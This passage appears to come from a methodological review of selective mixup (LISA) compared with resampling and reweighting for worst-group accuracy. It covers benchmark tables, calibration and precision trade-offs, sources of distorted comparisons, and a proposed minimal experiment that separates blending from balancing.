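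| Preprint titles | Subject among 172 categories | A gain on top of resampling |
| Hospital records | Readmission within 15 days | Almost nothing once the class shares were equal |

On Waterbirds, random mixup performed worse than ERM, which matches the results of Yao and colleagues. The best selective rule on this dataset was to mix examples with the same background but different classes.

The portraits dataset, where the test images come from later years than the training images, gives the best evidence that mixing itself helps. Mixing portraits of the same class beat ERM significantly, and since this method does not resample, the gain must come from the mixing. Adding class balancing gave the best result on this dataset.

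On the preprint titles, random mixup and selecting pairs without blending each improved on ERM, and selective mixup did better by combining the two effects. Sampling all 172 categories equally was very harmful, because the category proportions in the test data are closer to those in the training data than to equal ones. Selecting pairs without blending gave much better accuracy than selective mixup on titles from the training years, but worse accuracy on later ones.

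The hospital records show how closely a gain can follow the class proportions. The larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data. The two best methods trained on a mixture where it made up 64.3%. One blended the examples and the other didn't, and their scores were almost the same.

Teney and colleagues' chart for CivilComments does not support the statement in their general discussion that mixing is useful on that dataset. The rule "same background, different class" was clearly the best form of selective mixup, but it worked better without blending the pairs, and none of the variants beat drawing all groups equally often.

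They also tested their explanation by swapping the training and test years of the portraits, which made the test data less balanced than the training data. As predicted, the methods that had helped on the original dataset now did harm. This is strong evidence that the class proportions matter, because the images and methods were unchanged. The methods may also do harm in practice when a classifier is used on data less balanced than its training set.

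The study also has limits. In the main experiments on Waterbirds and CivilComments, Teney and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on features from a fixed network, so blending could not change the features. They report similar results for fully trained networks, but they tested only a few of the methods on Waterbirds and used a single seed on CivilComments. They chose the training settings to suit ERM, which may have put blending at a disadvantage. They also tested each pairing rule separately, whereas LISA alternates between two of them.

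Some of Yao and colleagues' results support the view that blending can help without resampling. On the three datasets where source and label are only weakly linked, they chose partners by label alone. LISA raised accuracy from 70.3% to 77.1% on tissue scans from a new hospital, from 32.3% to 35.5% on later satellite images in the worst region, and from 29.9% to 31.9% on cell images from new laboratory batches. The 95% intervals for all three gains exclude zero, though not by much. These results show that blending can make a network more robust in general, but they are not evidence that it removes a spurious feature.

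### An independent benchmark

In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets with one code base. Their networks, mostly ResNet-50 and BERT, are now old, but the benchmark remains the broadest comparison of mixup and LISA with plain balancing. Each method had 16 random trials to find its settings, followed by three runs with the best ones. These are worst-group accuracies in per cent when the group labels are known:

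| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 82.6 |
| Random mixup | 78.2 | 57.8 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 85.6 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 85.6 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.5 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 84.1 |

LISA beat both resampling and reweighting on three of these datasets and lost to both on the other two. It did worse on some of the medical data. In predicting deaths from clinical notes, LISA scored 58.0% on the worst group and resampling scored 68.0%. On chest X-rays where the hospital is the spurious feature, ERM, random mixup and LISA never predicted pneumonia, so all three scored 0.0% on the worst group despite an average accuracy of 98.3%. Reweighting scored 19.4% on the worst group.

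Resampling and reweighting both balance the same groups, but their results on Waterbirds differ by 9.2 points. LISA beats one by 11.0 points and the other by 1.8. A paper that compares its method with only one form of balancing can therefore report a large gain or almost none, depending on which it uses.

Yang and colleagues chose settings in this part of the benchmark using worst-group accuracy on the test set. The scores therefore show the best each method can do, not what a user should expect. This choice probably favours LISA over reweighting, because LISA has two more settings to adjust.

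Accuracies from this benchmark are not comparable with those of Yao and colleagues. On CivilComments, for instance, the training sets contained 148,304 and 269,038 comments. But one can compare the difference between two methods within each study. The table gives these differences in points, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard deviations:

| Difference | Dataset | Yao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
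|---|---|---|---|
| LISA minus reweighting | Waterbirds | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 1.8 ± 1.5 |
| LISA minus reweighting | CelebA | 6.0 ± 6.0 | −3.2 ± 2.9 |
| LISA minus reweighting | CivilComments | 3.4 ± 2.2 | 1.2 ± 0.7 |
| Random mixup minus ERM | Waterbirds | −7.5 ± 4.7 | 9.1 ± 11.6 |
| Random mixup minus ERM | CelebA | −1.4 ± 9.0 | −4.8 ± 3.1 |
| Random mixup minus ERM | CivilComments | 11.2 ± 8.0 | 2.4 ± 2.8 |

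In both studies, LISA performs slightly better on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The studies differ on which method is better on CelebA. Their results for random mixup on Waterbirds also conflict, and there Teney and colleagues agree with Yao and colleagues.

The distribution of λ may be part of the reason. For random mixup, Yang and colleagues drew α between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so half of the draws were above 100. At α = 100, nearly all values of λ lie between 0.43 and 0.57, so their random mixup often blended the two examples almost evenly. For LISA, they searched α from 0.1 to 10. Their comparison of LISA with random mixup therefore does not separate the effect of the choice of partner from the effect of the choice of λ.

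Another table in the same paper covers the case where group labels are unknown. There LISA and random mixup have identical scores and standard deviations on all 12 datasets, so the row labelled LISA evidently contains results for random mixup and is not evidence about selective pairing. Random mixup has an average worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 59.9% for ERM.

More recent papers have added little independent evidence on images, but Korakakis and colleagues did new runs of random mixup and LISA on text in their InterpoLL experiments.

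### Gains that cost something else

Worst-group accuracy can rise while other useful properties get worse. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues measured precision, the share of a network's predictions of a class that are correct. Precision in the lowest-scoring class was 76.4% for ERM, 65.1% for LISA and 63.2% for reweighting. LISA and reweighting labeled more people in the rare group correctly than ERM did, but they also produced more false positives.

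Mixing also changes how confident a network is. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On Waterbirds it was 12.9% for ERM, 7.0% for random mixup and 5.4% for LISA. On MetaShift it was 6.3%, 2.3% and 25.4% for the same three methods, so LISA was badly calibrated there even though its accuracy was respectable. These averages can hide large errors in small groups. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) therefore examines interpolation-based augmentation using multicalibration, which requires a model's probabilities to be accurate within each of many overlapping groups.

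### What distorts a comparison

The rule for choosing the final network can matter more than the training method. Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy each rule loses compared with choosing on the test set. Choosing by overall validation accuracy lost 7.2 points on Waterbirds, 18.6 on CelebA and 10.2 on average over all datasets. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, lost 0.8, 5.0 and 2.4 points. If one method's network is chosen using group labels and its competitor's by overall accuracy, the gap between them may have nothing to do with mixing.

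Trying more settings also tends to raise the best score, even when no setting is better than the others. If 16 settings are equally good and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 16 scores will beat their average by about 1.8 points on average. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by running the chosen settings again with new seeds. A paper that reports its best tuning run as the result leaves this inflation in its score.

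The number of seeds matters too. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods is:

| Seeds per method | Interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.3 points |
| 5 | ± 1.5 points |
| 10 | ± 0.9 points |
| 20 | ± 0.6 points |

When LISA beats reweighting, the margin is usually between one and six points, and ERM's results often vary by several points between runs. On Waterbirds, ERM's standard deviation was 4.7 points in Yang and colleagues' runs.

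Running more seeds does not reduce the error that comes from a small test group. If CelebA's test set has the same proportions as its training set, it contains about 170 blond men. An accuracy of 88% measured on 170 faces has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The two studies presumably used the same test faces, so this error does not explain why they disagree, but it limits how well either result predicts accuracy on other blond men.

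NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass or water, is an extreme case. Yang and colleagues planned 50 test images for each combination, but some groups must be smaller, because several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images. On NICO++, random mixup was 5.0 points worse than ERM when group labels were unknown and 5.1 points better when they were known. Neither method uses group labels in training, so the two comparisons can differ only in which training settings and final network were chosen.

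Taking the minimum over many groups also adds a bias. If a network had a true accuracy of 84% in all 360 combinations, with 50 test images for each, the worst measured group would typically score about 68% by chance alone. A method that only made the group accuracies less noisy would therefore appear to help the worst group.

Pretraining can matter more than anything discussed so far. Yang and colleagues used ERM to train the same vision transformer on Waterbirds from different pretrained weights. Its worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on the standard ImageNet dataset and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. This 31.5-point gain, which required no mixing or balancing, is larger than LISA's gain over ERM.

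Baseline scores differ between papers even when the type of network is the same. ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds for Sagawa and colleagues after full training, 63.7% for Yao and colleagues, 69.1% for Yang and colleagues and 72.6% for Giannone and colleagues. Group DRO scored 90.6% in one of these studies and 78.6% in another. A baseline copied from a different paper can therefore create or hide a gain of ten points for a new method.

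Errors in code and data cause some of these differences. Teney and colleagues found duplicated data in one published version of CivilComments and unexplained constants in the code for LISA. On the hospital records, the published baseline did worse than always predicting the larger class. This had gone unnoticed because about 70% accuracy looks reasonable on unbalanced data. Teney and colleagues reran every baseline in their own code and did not compare their results with published scores.

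### A minimal test

The following test separates resampling from blending. It compares nine settings with the same network, pretrained weights and data:

| Method | How often examples appear | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | In the training proportions | None |
| Equal groups | Every group equally often | None |
| Selected pairs, unblended | As the pairing rule dictates | None |
| Random mixup | In the training proportions | Three distributions of λ |
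| Selective mixup | As the pairing rule dictates | Three distributions of λ |

1. **Use Beta(0.2, 0.2), Uniform(0, 1) and Beta(8, 8) for λ.** The smaller share of a blend is then 10%, 25% or 40% on average, which covers light to heavy blending. For text, the minority share from Uniform(0, 0.5) is worth adding.
2. **Build the unblended control from the same code as selective mixup** by setting λ to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pairing and the batch size then stay the same. A blend shows the network two images at once, so the control should also train for twice as many steps in a second version, in case it simply needs longer.
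3. **Give every method the same number of trials** for the learning rate and weight decay. Choose settings and the final network by worst-group accuracy on validation data, or by worst-class accuracy if there are no group labels. Leave the test set alone until all choices are final.
4. **Run each setting with ten new seeds,** which makes 90 runs. If that is too expensive, begin with a linear classifier on fixed features. Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single laptop.
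5. **Report the accuracy and the number of test images for every group,** not just the minimum, together with average accuracy, precision and calibration error. Give the interval across seeds for each difference between methods. A second interval, from resampling the test images within each group, shows how much depends on the particular images.
6. **Publish the results for all three distributions of λ.** If blending had no effect, the chance that at least one of three independent comparisons would look significant at the 95% level is 14%. One way to avoid this is to pick a single distribution on the validation data and test only that one.

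The decisive comparison is between selective mixup and the same pairs unblended. If the interval for the difference is narrow and includes zero, blending adds no useful gain on that dataset. If selective mixup is clearly better, it must also beat the equal-groups baseline to justify the extra work, since that baseline takes only a few lines of code. If random mixup beats ERM but selective mixup does not beat its unblended control, that would suggest that blending prevents memorisation but that balancing already prevents it.

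A result on one dataset may not hold on another. Using the same code, Teney and colleagues found that mixing gave no benefit on Waterbirds but a clear benefit on the portraits. Where possible, the test should therefore use data from the setting where the classifier will be used, with groups in the proportions expected there.
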